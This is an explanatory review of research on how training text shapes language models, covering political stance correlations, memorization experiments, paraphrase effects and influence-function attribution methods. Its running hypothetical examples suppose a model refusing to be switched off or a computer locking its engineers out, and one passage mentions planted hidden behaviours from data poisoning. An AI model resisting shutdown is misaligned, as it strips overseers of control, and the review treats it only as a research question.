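Political opinions resemble dispositions more than facts or word senses do, because they appear as a consistent lean across many questions and no single answer is correct. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the lean of the training text and of the models separately. They took random samples of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 documents from the pretraining and midtraining data of OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They then used language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to label whether the political ones supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanded welfare or restrictive migration.

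If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the stance of the corpus is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}.$$

If 700 documents are in favour and 300 are against, the score is 0.4. Documents that never mention the subject don't affect it, so the score is a conditional frequency rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

Ceron and colleagues tested the models with 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They worded each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each wording, or 2,160 answers per statement.

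About 5.4% of the pretraining and midtraining documents were politically engaged, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. Across the eight policies, the stance of the OLMo 3 base model correlated at 0.92 with that of its main pretraining corpus. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and 0.66 for Pythia. The Pythia result was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the large number of invalid answers. Law and order was the policy on which most of the corpora leaned least and most of the models had the weakest stance.

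Post-training added little to the match between the model's political stance and that of its training data. The example conversations for OLMo 3 contained less political material than the pretraining data, but in that material left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. After training on these conversations, the model's stance correlated with theirs at 0.96, only slightly above the correlation between the base model and its pretraining data.

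These correlations are what one would expect if conditional frequency shaped opinions, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on eight policies, and the 95% interval for Falcon2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The larger problem is that the corpora lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues chose models whose training data don't overlap, yet the stances of the corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. A model's opinions would probably match another model's corpus about as well as its own. A stronger test would need a corpus with a clearly different lean, and a model trained on it whose opinions differed accordingly. Ceron and colleagues describe their own result as an association, not a cause. (They also cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found a strong correlation for opinions on US Supreme Court cases.)

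A correlation also doesn't measure scale. If 60% of the documents support a policy and the model supports it in 95% of its answers, the correlation can still be close to 1 if the model exaggerates the other policies in proportion. The corpus count also gives every document equal weight, whether it is a dry budget summary or a furious speech. If the majority side also wrote the more forceful documents, the correlation would be just as high even if those documents had most of the influence on the model.

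### What a count leaves out

People tend to write about popular subjects not only more often but also more clearly, in more kinds of document and from more points of view, and any of these might help a model learn. *KoAGE* (2026) tested whether models know newly coined Korean words. Accuracy rose with the number of times a word appeared in a reference corpus. But among words with the same number of mentions, accuracy was still 3.5 percentage points higher for each additional year the word had been in use before the model's training data ended. Older words may have had time to collect definitions and varied examples. The corpus may also have missed many of their uses, since it was only a stand-in for the real training text.

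Exact-match counts can mislead even when the right corpus is available. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) points out that an exact search misses a sentence if a reprint has different punctuation or a curly quotation mark, so its count is a minimum. The public index for OLMo-2 also leaves out the selected data from the short final stage of training, so it can't be used to study those late examples.

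Deciding what to count is a more serious difficulty for dispositions. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied 1,270 criteria for judging jokes, stories, patents and other texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labels texts by a criterion. A second model sees the labels and writes a rule that would produce them, and the first applies this rule to new texts. If the new labels agree with those the original criterion gives, the second model has recovered the criterion. Spangher and colleagues repeated this with 14 models of 1.2 to 73 billion parameters and recorded how capable a model had to be before it acquired each criterion.

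The order in which models acquired the criteria did not correlate with how often the words in a criterion's name appear in the training data. Models acquired some criteria much earlier than frequency would predict, and acquired some with common names, such as "active voice" and "provide context", late.

This measure of exposure is coarse because it counts the name of a criterion instead of examples of it. A book of jokes may contain hundreds of surprise endings and never use the phrase "surprise ending". Similarly, a story in which a computer locks its engineers out of the control room is an example of resisting shutdown even if it never uses the words "shutdown" or "self-preservation". The result is therefore evidence against using a keyword search to estimate how much training a model has had in some behaviour, but it doesn't show that exposure is unimportant.

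### Editing the text and training again

Researchers can avoid many of these confounds by changing the text and repeating the training. Nadkarni and colleagues select test items on which the model shows some behaviour at a particular point in training, then match those items to documents in the stretch of text just before that point. They edit or replace the matched documents, return to the model snapshot from before that stretch and train again, keeping the remaining documents in their original order. Even exact reruns gave slightly different results, so they repeated each version three to five times.

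For facts, the researchers chose items that OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters had just learned, and replaced every document in that stretch of training that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which was 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The models then got fewer of the facts right, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer prevented the learning completely, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the results.

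The reverse experiment moved documents containing both terms earlier in training. The models learned more of the facts sooner, but not all of them.

So co-occurrence does cause learning, but it leaves much unexplained. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that the models may have drawn on documents from before the edited stretch, or connected the subject and the answer through a chain of other documents. Many matched documents also don't state the fact. For example, "Paris" and "France" can appear together in a restaurant review.

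For exam questions, which often lack an obvious pair of terms, Nadkarni and colleagues instead used a keyword search and replaced about a thousand of the best-matching documents per question. Accuracy on those questions fell by 13 to 42 percentage points but again stayed well above the baseline. When GPT-5 judged a sample of the matches from all their search methods, it found that between 10% and 61% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the method.

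Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment on gender bias comes closer to testing a disposition. It used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", followed by a question about whom the pronoun refers to. A biased model answers correctly when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the profession and wrongly when it doesn't. The researchers found the documents that mentioned these professions and changed all the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender. After retraining, both models were less biased about professions stereotyped as male and those stereotyped as female. The smaller model, which had been more biased, changed more.

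This experiment is better evidence for conditional frequency than any of the correlations, because the edit changes which pronouns accompany a profession but leaves the number of documents about it and nearly all of their wording the same. The edit is still rough, because it also swaps pronouns that refer to someone else in the document. The retraining covered only 150 to 500 steps near the start of pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change would last through the rest. It also didn't vary how vivid the documents were, which might matter.

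Models can also learn from frequency which forms to avoid. English speakers say "donated the books to the library" but not "donated the library the books", even though "gave the library the books" is fine. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, examined whether models learn such restrictions from the verb's overall frequency or from the dominance of one competing form. They measured how much more surprisal per word a model assigns to the unusual form than to the usual one. Here too, the conditional frequency of the form mattered more than the count of the verb. Among verbs that were equally frequent overall, the gap in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 2.36 bits for those with a dominant competing form and 0.91 bits for those without one.

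They then tested cause and effect in GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, by training it further on 5,000 sentences per condition. The starting gap was just over 0.9 bits per word.

| Change to ten verbs | Effect on the gap, in bits per word |
|---|---|
| Usual form three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms equally frequent | −0.43 |
| Unusual form three times as frequent | −0.29 |

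Ten other verbs, for which the model saw balanced data, changed by only 0.03 bits. The size of the effect correlated more strongly with the change in the proportion of the two forms (0.84) than with the change in raw frequency (0.41).

Tripling the usual form thus had two and a half times the effect of tripling the unusual one. A simple surprise account would predict the opposite, because the model gave the unusual form a lower probability, so each example of it should have changed the model more. Guo and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that an established form suppresses its competitors, but they acknowledge that pretraining may explain it instead. GPT-2 had already seen far more of the usual form, so tripling that form reinforced an existing tendency, while tripling the unusual form had to overcome it.

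Conditional frequency does not easily explain these numbers either. Suppose a verb takes its usual form in 70 of 100 sentences. Tripling the unusual form gives 90 unusual sentences to 70 usual ones, so it should have reduced the gap more than making the forms equal did, but it reduced the gap less. The experiment used ten verbs, one very small model and training that began only after pretraining had finished, so it is weak evidence for any general rule that common habits are easier to strengthen than to undo.

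## Memorization: repetition and dilution

When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents and trained again, the models might still have drawn on earlier documents about the same facts. Researchers studying memorization can avoid this problem by inserting texts that appear nowhere else in the corpus, each a known number of times.

Early studies had to rely on text that happened to repeat. As *Merlin* (2026) recounts, Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. But *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that many repeated texts also have near-copies, so studies may attribute memorization to the exact copies when the near-copies caused it. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, notes that a model that seems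 to recall a text it saw once has often just completed a familiar template.

### The Hubble experiment

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, dealt with these confounds by assigning the number of copies at random. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination, they trained one model on the ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with extra texts inserted. These texts included passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, biographies of invented people, chat logs and test questions. They inserted each text 0 to 256 times, scattered across training, and removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts. Because the number of copies was random, passages with many copies were no simpler or more famous on average than the rest.

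They measured memorization in three ways. The first was the loss, averaged over the tokens of a passage, which should be lower for passages the model has seen. The second was a choice between alternatives, such as two wordings of a news sentence, only one of which was in the training data. The third and most demanding was generation, in which the model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 100 exactly.

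Loss and exact generation can disagree when there are few copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the loss showed clear memorization of Wikipedia passages inserted four times, but exact generation showed none until passages were inserted 16 times. This gap is expected because a single wrong token counts as failure in exact generation. If a model gets each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes 100 tokens correctly only 0.6% of the time. At 99% per token, it succeeds 37% of the time.

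A failed test also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the text. Each invented person had a long identification code. The models could pick the right code from a list and write it out when given the rest of the biography, but couldn't produce it from the person's name alone.

### How many copies it takes

One way to express the loss results is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text that the researchers held out. A model that remembers nothing should score about 0.5. These are the scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

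| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The larger model memorizes text from fewer copies. On book passages, the smaller model needed 64 copies to reach the score that the larger one reached with 16. A single copy left almost no detectable trace in either. The 8-billion-parameter counterpart trained without the book passages scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so a score of 0.54 could easily be chance. The exact values depend on the details of the test. For exam questions inserted 16 times, Wei and colleagues report 0.86 for the larger model, while *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*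 (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.72 for the same model.

The size of the corpus matters too. On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from a given number of copies than the one trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution, and conclude that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the corpus. The result is evidence that the number of copies isn't all that matters, at least for verbatim text, but two corpus sizes are too few to show that memorization depends only on relative frequency. The larger corpus also put five times as much text between copies, which gave the model more opportunity to forget. Forgetting does seem to play a part, since texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training showed no measurable memorization by the end.

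Dilution is compatible with conditional frequency. Wherever the opening of an inserted passage appeared in the corpus, the same words followed, so the conditional frequency of the continuation was close to 100% whether the corpus had 100 or 500 billion tokens. A model that fitted its data perfectly would recite the passage after training on a single copy. Hubble measures how far real training falls short of that fit when a rare text competes with the rest of the corpus for parameters and training time.

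By the same reasoning, unrelated text could weaken a disposition that rests on a few unusual documents, even though it leaves the conditional frequency unchanged. A disposition that many kinds of text support would be harder to dilute, because a larger corpus would bring more of that support with it. This would fit the finding of Merullo and colleagues that the number of mentions a model needs to learn a fact doesn't grow with the amount of training text. Facts on the web come in many wordings, while Hubble's core models saw exact copies, which may be part of the reason for the difference. (Planted hidden behaviours are another apparent exception, since Souly and colleagues (2025) report that they require a nearly constant number of documents.)

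These results don't show how much the largest current models memorize. Those models have more parameters than the Hubble models, which should make them memorize more, but they also train on far more text, which should dilute each document.

### Exact copies and paraphrases

Wei and colleagues tested whether memorization depends on wording by training two more models on 100 billion tokens, replacing the copies of each biography with the same number of paraphrases. The original biographies all followed one template, which gave the person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and identification code in that order.

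Exact copies worked better when the test resembled the training text. When the prompt contained the whole biography except for one detail, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies picked the missing detail from a list 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the model trained on paraphrases. But when the prompt gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases recalled more if the biography had appeared many times. A model that has only seen the university after the birthplace can use the birthplace as a cue, while one that has seen the details in many arrangements has to connect each of them to the person.

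The advantage depended on model size, as the 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases couldn't write out the details at all when given a name. It also didn't extend to exam questions, since both models answered the original questions no better than chance after training on paraphrases of them. The exam result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28%, where guessing gives 25%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases may have been unable to handle such multiple-choice questions, whatever it had learned.

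Earlier studies of paraphrasing also conflict. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that paraphrasing raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%, while Hoyeon Chang and colleagues (2024) found that it made factual learning worse. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the conflict to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li used a batch size of 96, and Chang's group used 2,048.

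In Lee and colleagues' experiments with small batches, a 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the same wording, then got sharply worse because it was fitting that wording too closely. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40 exposures. Large batches contain enough other text to prevent this overfitting, so paraphrases add little.

These exposures came in consecutive steps, so they are also evidence about repetition within a short span. Placing copies close together doesn't always strengthen their effect. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a related finding in models trained on up to 100 million words. Putting an exact repeat in the same window of text as the original made the models worse at using a source passage to predict related text, while putting a restatement there made them better. Both effects were much smaller when the two passages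 were in separate windows.

### Retelling the same content

A paraphrase changes the words but keeps the structure and point of view. Real texts on the same material vary more: a scientific paper, for instance, is discussed in blog posts, textbook chapters and forum questions. To test whether this variety matters, Lee and colleagues collected 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports too recent to be in their models' training data. They had a language model retell each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then continued training existing models on different mixtures, keeping the number of tokens about each document the same.

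One version of the experiment resumed the original pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model for 100 steps. The first column gives the log-probability the model assigns to exact phrases from the originals, and values closer to zero mean it remembers the wording better. The other two columns give accuracy on multiple-choice questions, one on facts stated in the originals and the other on conclusions that follow from them.

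| Text about each document | Exact phrases | Facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on retellings memorized the wording less well than any other model trained on the documents, yet it answered the most questions correctly. The retellings can't have helped by repeating the answers more often, because they contained the tested phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases. Repeating the original greatly improved memorization of its phrases but barely helped with inferences.

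In the main experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from retellings, and the benefit grew with size up to 32 billion parameters. A language model wrote nearly all the retellings, though a small test with human-written ones for two documents gave similar results. Discussion of a text also seems to help a model understand the text more than it helps the model recite it. Wei and colleagues found no noticeable difference between how well their smaller model memorized passages from popular books and from obscure ones, and only a slight difference in the larger model. They had expected both models to memorize the popular books better, since people write more about them.

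Variety may matter because a model has to learn both a fact and how to use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that had learned facts from repeated statements often gave answers that were only roughly right. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points for models that had learned from varied examples.

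Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated the two kinds of learning. They taught a small model invented capitals using plain statements, and another model the same capitals using statements, questions, dialogue and other forms. Both models then learned a new set of capitals from statements alone. Each could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries. When the prompt was the list entry "- Capital of X:", the model that had seen only statements never gave the right answer, even after four times as much training on the new facts. The other model answered correctly 98% of the time, although neither had seen that list form.

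The earlier examples didn't have to be true. A model trained on entries with the wrong capitals, in a similar form without the dash, still gave 64% of the new capitals correctly in the list form. So a model may learn a text thoroughly but not use it in a new kind of prompt unless other documents have taught it to connect the two. The same could apply to dispositions. A model might learn from novels how machines respond to shutdown, but use that pattern in its own role as an assistant only if other text links fictional machines with AI assistants.

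### Memorized test questions and new ones

Test questions can be used to check directly whether memorization carries over to new questions. In Hubble's models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on that question in three of the tests. On held-out questions from the same tests, the models generally did no better than their twins, apart from small gains on one test of factual knowledge and on some versions of a test about completing everyday scenes.

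Inserting questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, lowered the models' accuracy on new WinoGrande questions. The test's questions come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. For example, in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large," "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Hubble's training data never contained both members of a pair. The models did even worse on the partner of a memorized question than on new questions, presumably because the familiar wording led them to the memorized answer. When the researchers inserted questions in a multiple-choice format and then tested the models on the same questions as sentences to complete, more copies led to lower accuracy.

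Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found more carry-over. When they fine-tuned existing models on reworded test questions, accuracy also rose on other questions from the same test, but not on related tests. The models seem to have learned something specific to that test rather than a general skill. Fine-tuning concentrates such examples in a short final stage, whereas Hubble scattered them through pretraining, which may explain the difference in carry-over.

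### From a memorized character to a disposition

Hubble's closest test of a disposition uses chat logs written by people who had each received a short description of a character, such as a dancer who hates country music. Wei and colleagues inserted the chats into the training data under invented usernames, without the descriptions, then tested whether the models could pick the right description for a username from ten options. The models had memorized the chats but did little better than guessing. When they had to match a description to one of ten usernames instead, the best result was 34%, for chats that had appeared 64 times. The models also assigned lower probability to the descriptions as they memorized the chats more strongly. A model can therefore memorize what a character says without being able to infer reliably what the character is like.

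This makes it unlikely that many copies of one vivid story would be enough to give a model a general tendency. Seven hundred copies of a thriller about a computer that refuses to be switched off should make the model better at reciting that thriller. Seven hundred different stories with that ending seem much more likely to teach the pattern, because it is all they have in common. A corpus count that treats the two as equal would therefore overstate the effect of the copies. This is an inference from experiments on facts, exam questions and chat logs, none of which measured how a model behaves when it can choose what to do.

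A text can affect a model that can't recite it. Wei and colleagues started from a corpus whose compilers had already removed duplicates, so the models probably saw most documents only once, and a single copy of a passage was barely detectable. The models still learned grammar, facts and everything else they could do from those documents. A disposition could likewise come from thousands of stories, none of which the model can recite.

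## How the influence of a training document is estimated

*Training data attribution* estimates how much each training document contributed to a given answer. It is an alternative to searching the model's answers for familiar passages, which will not reveal the source of a disposition if it comes from thousands of stories that the model cannot recite.

### The effect of one document

Suppose a model refuses to be switched off, and a researcher wants to know how much one novel in its training data contributed to the refusal. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the novel and compare the probability of refusal. Doing this for every document in a corpus of a billion would take a billion training runs. Even a single comparison would be unreliable, because the same data can produce different models depending on the random starting values and the order of the documents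 (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025, *MAGIC*).

An *influence function* estimates a document's effect without retraining the model, by calculating what would happen if the document counted very slightly more or less. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from removing the document and from changing the mixture of data, and warn that an estimate for one of these changes isn't valid for the others. Whether frequency shapes a disposition is a question about mixtures, because it concerns whole kinds of document.

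### Deriving the formula

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, start from a model whose parameters $\theta^\star$ give the lowest possible average loss on $N$ documents. Give one document $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, and the best parameters become

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

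Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy of the document, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it. At a minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \nabla L(z_i,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ must be zero as well. At $\epsilon = 0$ that gives

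$$H\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^\star) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

$H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it describes how the loss curves in every direction. Now let the query $q$ be the answer under study, with loss $L(q,\theta)$ equal to minus its log-probability. By the chain rule, the log-probability of the answer changes with $\epsilon$ at the rate

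$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z,\theta^\star).$$

The first factor is the query's gradient, which determines which parameter changes would make the answer more probable. The last is the document's gradient, which determines how training on the document would change each parameter. The inverse curvature matrix between them corrects for the rest of the corpus. One more document can move the parameters far only in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because where the loss curves steeply, even a small move makes the model much worse on other documents.

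Take a model with two parameters, and suppose that

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query's gradient is $(1, 1)$, a thriller's is $(3, 0)$ and a news report's is $(0, 1)$. The thriller's influence is $1 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, and the news report's is $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$. Without the curvature matrix, the numbers would be 3 and 1, and the thriller would rank first. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, a second copy of the thriller raises the answer's log-probability by about 0.0003, and a second copy of the news report raises it by about 0.002. A document with the gradient $(0, -1)$ would have an influence of −2 and make the answer less probable.

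The formula accounts for surprise, because the document's gradient contains the difference between prediction and outcome. But it uses the gradient at the end of training. A document that taught the model a lot early on may have almost no gradient left by then, because the model has learned to predict it. This saturation could make common material look unimportant. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that the share of top-ranked passages stating the fact in question fell for the most common facts, which occurred at least 10,000 times. They suggest saturation as one possible reason and ambiguous test questions as another.

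### Making the calculation feasible

Real language models don't satisfy the derivation's assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $H$ with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and added a small constant to the curvature in every direction. The result estimates the effect of fitting the extra document while keeping the parameters, and the model's outputs on the training data, close to where they ended up. This differs slightly from the effect of retraining, and they expect it to miss larger reorganisations that happen during training.

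For a model with a billion parameters, the curvature matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. *EK-FAC* approximates it by treating each layer of the model separately and building the layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, but the two small matrices have only a million each. EK-FAC takes the main directions of curvature from these matrices and then measures the curvature along each direction again, a step that the simpler K-FAC omits. "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" used EK-FAC to calculate influences in models of up to 52 billion parameters, although only through one type of layer and for a fraction of the pretraining text.

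TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, is cheap enough to search a whole corpus. They applied it to all 365 million passages used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. It divides each component of a passage's gradient by its typical size, compresses the gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects for curvature and scales the result to length 1. If $G(z)$ is the gradient before the last step, the score is

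$$\frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert} \cdot \frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

TrackStar scales the two gradients to the same length, so its score is the cosine of the angle between them and depends only on their directions. Without the scaling, long and irrelevant passages often ranked near the top because their gradients were large. But the scaling also removes differences in magnitude, which matter for salience. If two documents push the parameters in the same direction and one pushes ten times as hard, perhaps because its ending is more surprising, they get the same score. TrackStar can therefore find documents that push towards an answer, but adding their scores together doesn't give their total effect.

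MAGIC doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It treats training as a chain of updates and works backwards along it from the finished model, much as ordinary training works backwards through the layers of a network. If $s_t$ is the state of the model before update $t$ and $a_i$ is the weight of document $i$, then

$$\frac{df}{da_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}} \, \frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial a_i},$$

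where $f$ is the quantity to be explained, such as the log-probability of an answer. The second factor is the document's immediate effect on update $t$, and the first is what remains of that effect after all the later updates. MAGIC therefore takes account of when a document appeared and what the learning rate was at the time, which the other two methods ignore.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model did. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), on which MAGIC builds, calculated gradients of this kind for models of up to 2 billion parameters, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many queries at once. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a document's weight has a roughly proportional effect. Many standard training procedures need adjusting to meet this condition.

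### Tests by retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained the model on the rest, and compared the change in its loss with the change MAGIC had predicted. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for training a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning a 2-billion-parameter language model. The correlation declined as they removed more, up to 20%.

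On the same language model, EK-FAC and TRAK (a forerunner of TrackStar) did no better than guessing. Their predictions were so far from the right order of magnitude that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. This was a hard test, because one random 1% of the data has much the same effect as another. A method might fail to predict such small differences but still find the most relevant documents. The test also covered only fine-tuning.

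Repeating pretraining was impractical, so Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. For the ten highest-ranked passages per question, the average increase was 2.11 percentage points with TrackStar and 0.83 with BM25, a standard search method that matches words. But BM25 was much better at finding passages that stated the fact in question. When they searched a smaller collection of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52. Some influential passages only made the answer more likely in general, for example by mentioning the right city in another context.

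So a document can influence an answer without containing evidence for it. However, the test favours TrackStar, because the score and the extra step both depend on the gradient at the end of training. The test doesn't show which passages originally taught the model the fact.

### Tests on text with a known property

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring training text has the property a model needed to learn, such as a particular grammatical construction. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others from scratch after removing every sentence they could find with that property. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences had presumably made the difference. Then they mixed the removed sentences into 5 million sampled training sentences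 and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

To isolate the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one that was otherwise nearly identical. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, these are the percentages of top-ten sentences that had the relevant construction:

| Correct and incorrect sentence | Plain gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
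|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 77 | 78 | 86 |
| "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 37 | 15 | 50 |
| "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 12 | 20 | 30 |

For facts, the best result was 35% in that corpus and 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. These figures are far above chance, since sentences about any one fact are very rare, but most of the top-ranked sentences still did not mention both the subject and the answer. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to length 1, because it gives a single mention more weight in a short text.

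A highly ranked sentence that lacks the property isn't necessarily a mistake by the method. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by Dai and colleagues (2026) in which removing influential sentences that lacked the target construction reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so some of this indirect evidence does contribute to learning. But this also makes a disposition harder to explain, because the obvious common theme of the top documents may not be the reason they rank highly. If ten stories about lonely robots rank highest for an answer about shutdown, the model might have drawn on the robots, the loneliness or a turn of phrase.

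The comparison with an incorrect sentence also mattered. For the constructions with "himself" and "anymore", influence on the correct sentence alone did not reliably identify the relevant text. A grammatical sentence can be contrasted with a version containing an error, but a polite refusal to be switched off could be contrasted with many possible answers, and the ranking may depend on which one the researcher chooses. The study used one training run per condition and did not test how scores depend on the number of relevant examples or when they appeared in training, so it can't show whether the methods over- or underestimate the influence of common or late examples.

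The methods also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of four types, based on gradients, the model's internal states, similarity measured by a separate model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets, and every method scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. Methods of different types ranked the documents very differently. Even two gradient-based methods, plain gradient similarity and one that corrects for curvature, had a negligible average rank correlation.

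Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When both methods were of the same type, the predictions were usually right more than 75% of the time. But they fitted the relationship separately for each query and allowed it to be negative, so two methods could pass the test even if one ranked the documents in roughly the reverse order of the other. They used fine-tuned models and a curvature correction that takes less computation than EK-FAC, and did not test which method was right. Still, a conclusion about pretraining data is safer if it holds under more than one type of method.

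### Count times mean influence

All these tests concern individual documents, whereas the question of frequency and salience concerns kinds of document. If a corpus contains $n$ documents of some kind with a mean influence of $\bar I$ on an answer, their total influence is approximately

$$I_{\text{total}} = n\bar I.$$

Frequency determines $n$, and salience can raise $\bar I$. Suppose 10,000 dull reports about machines each have an influence of 0.001 on a model's refusal to be switched off, and 20 thrillers each have an influence of 0.3. The reports contribute more in total (10, against 6 for the thrillers), but a list of the 20 most influential documents would contain only the thrillers. Such a list is biased towards salience even if every score is exact.

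On the scale that Grosse and colleagues use, an influence of 1 means that adding a copy of the text would raise the log-probability of an answer by 1. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a text with an influence above 1. They concluded that the model had learned these answers from many texts together. In their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That is a large share for so few texts, but the other 99% still accounted for about half or more. The calculation leaves out negative influences, so it may exaggerate the contribution of ordinary texts, many of which could cancel out.

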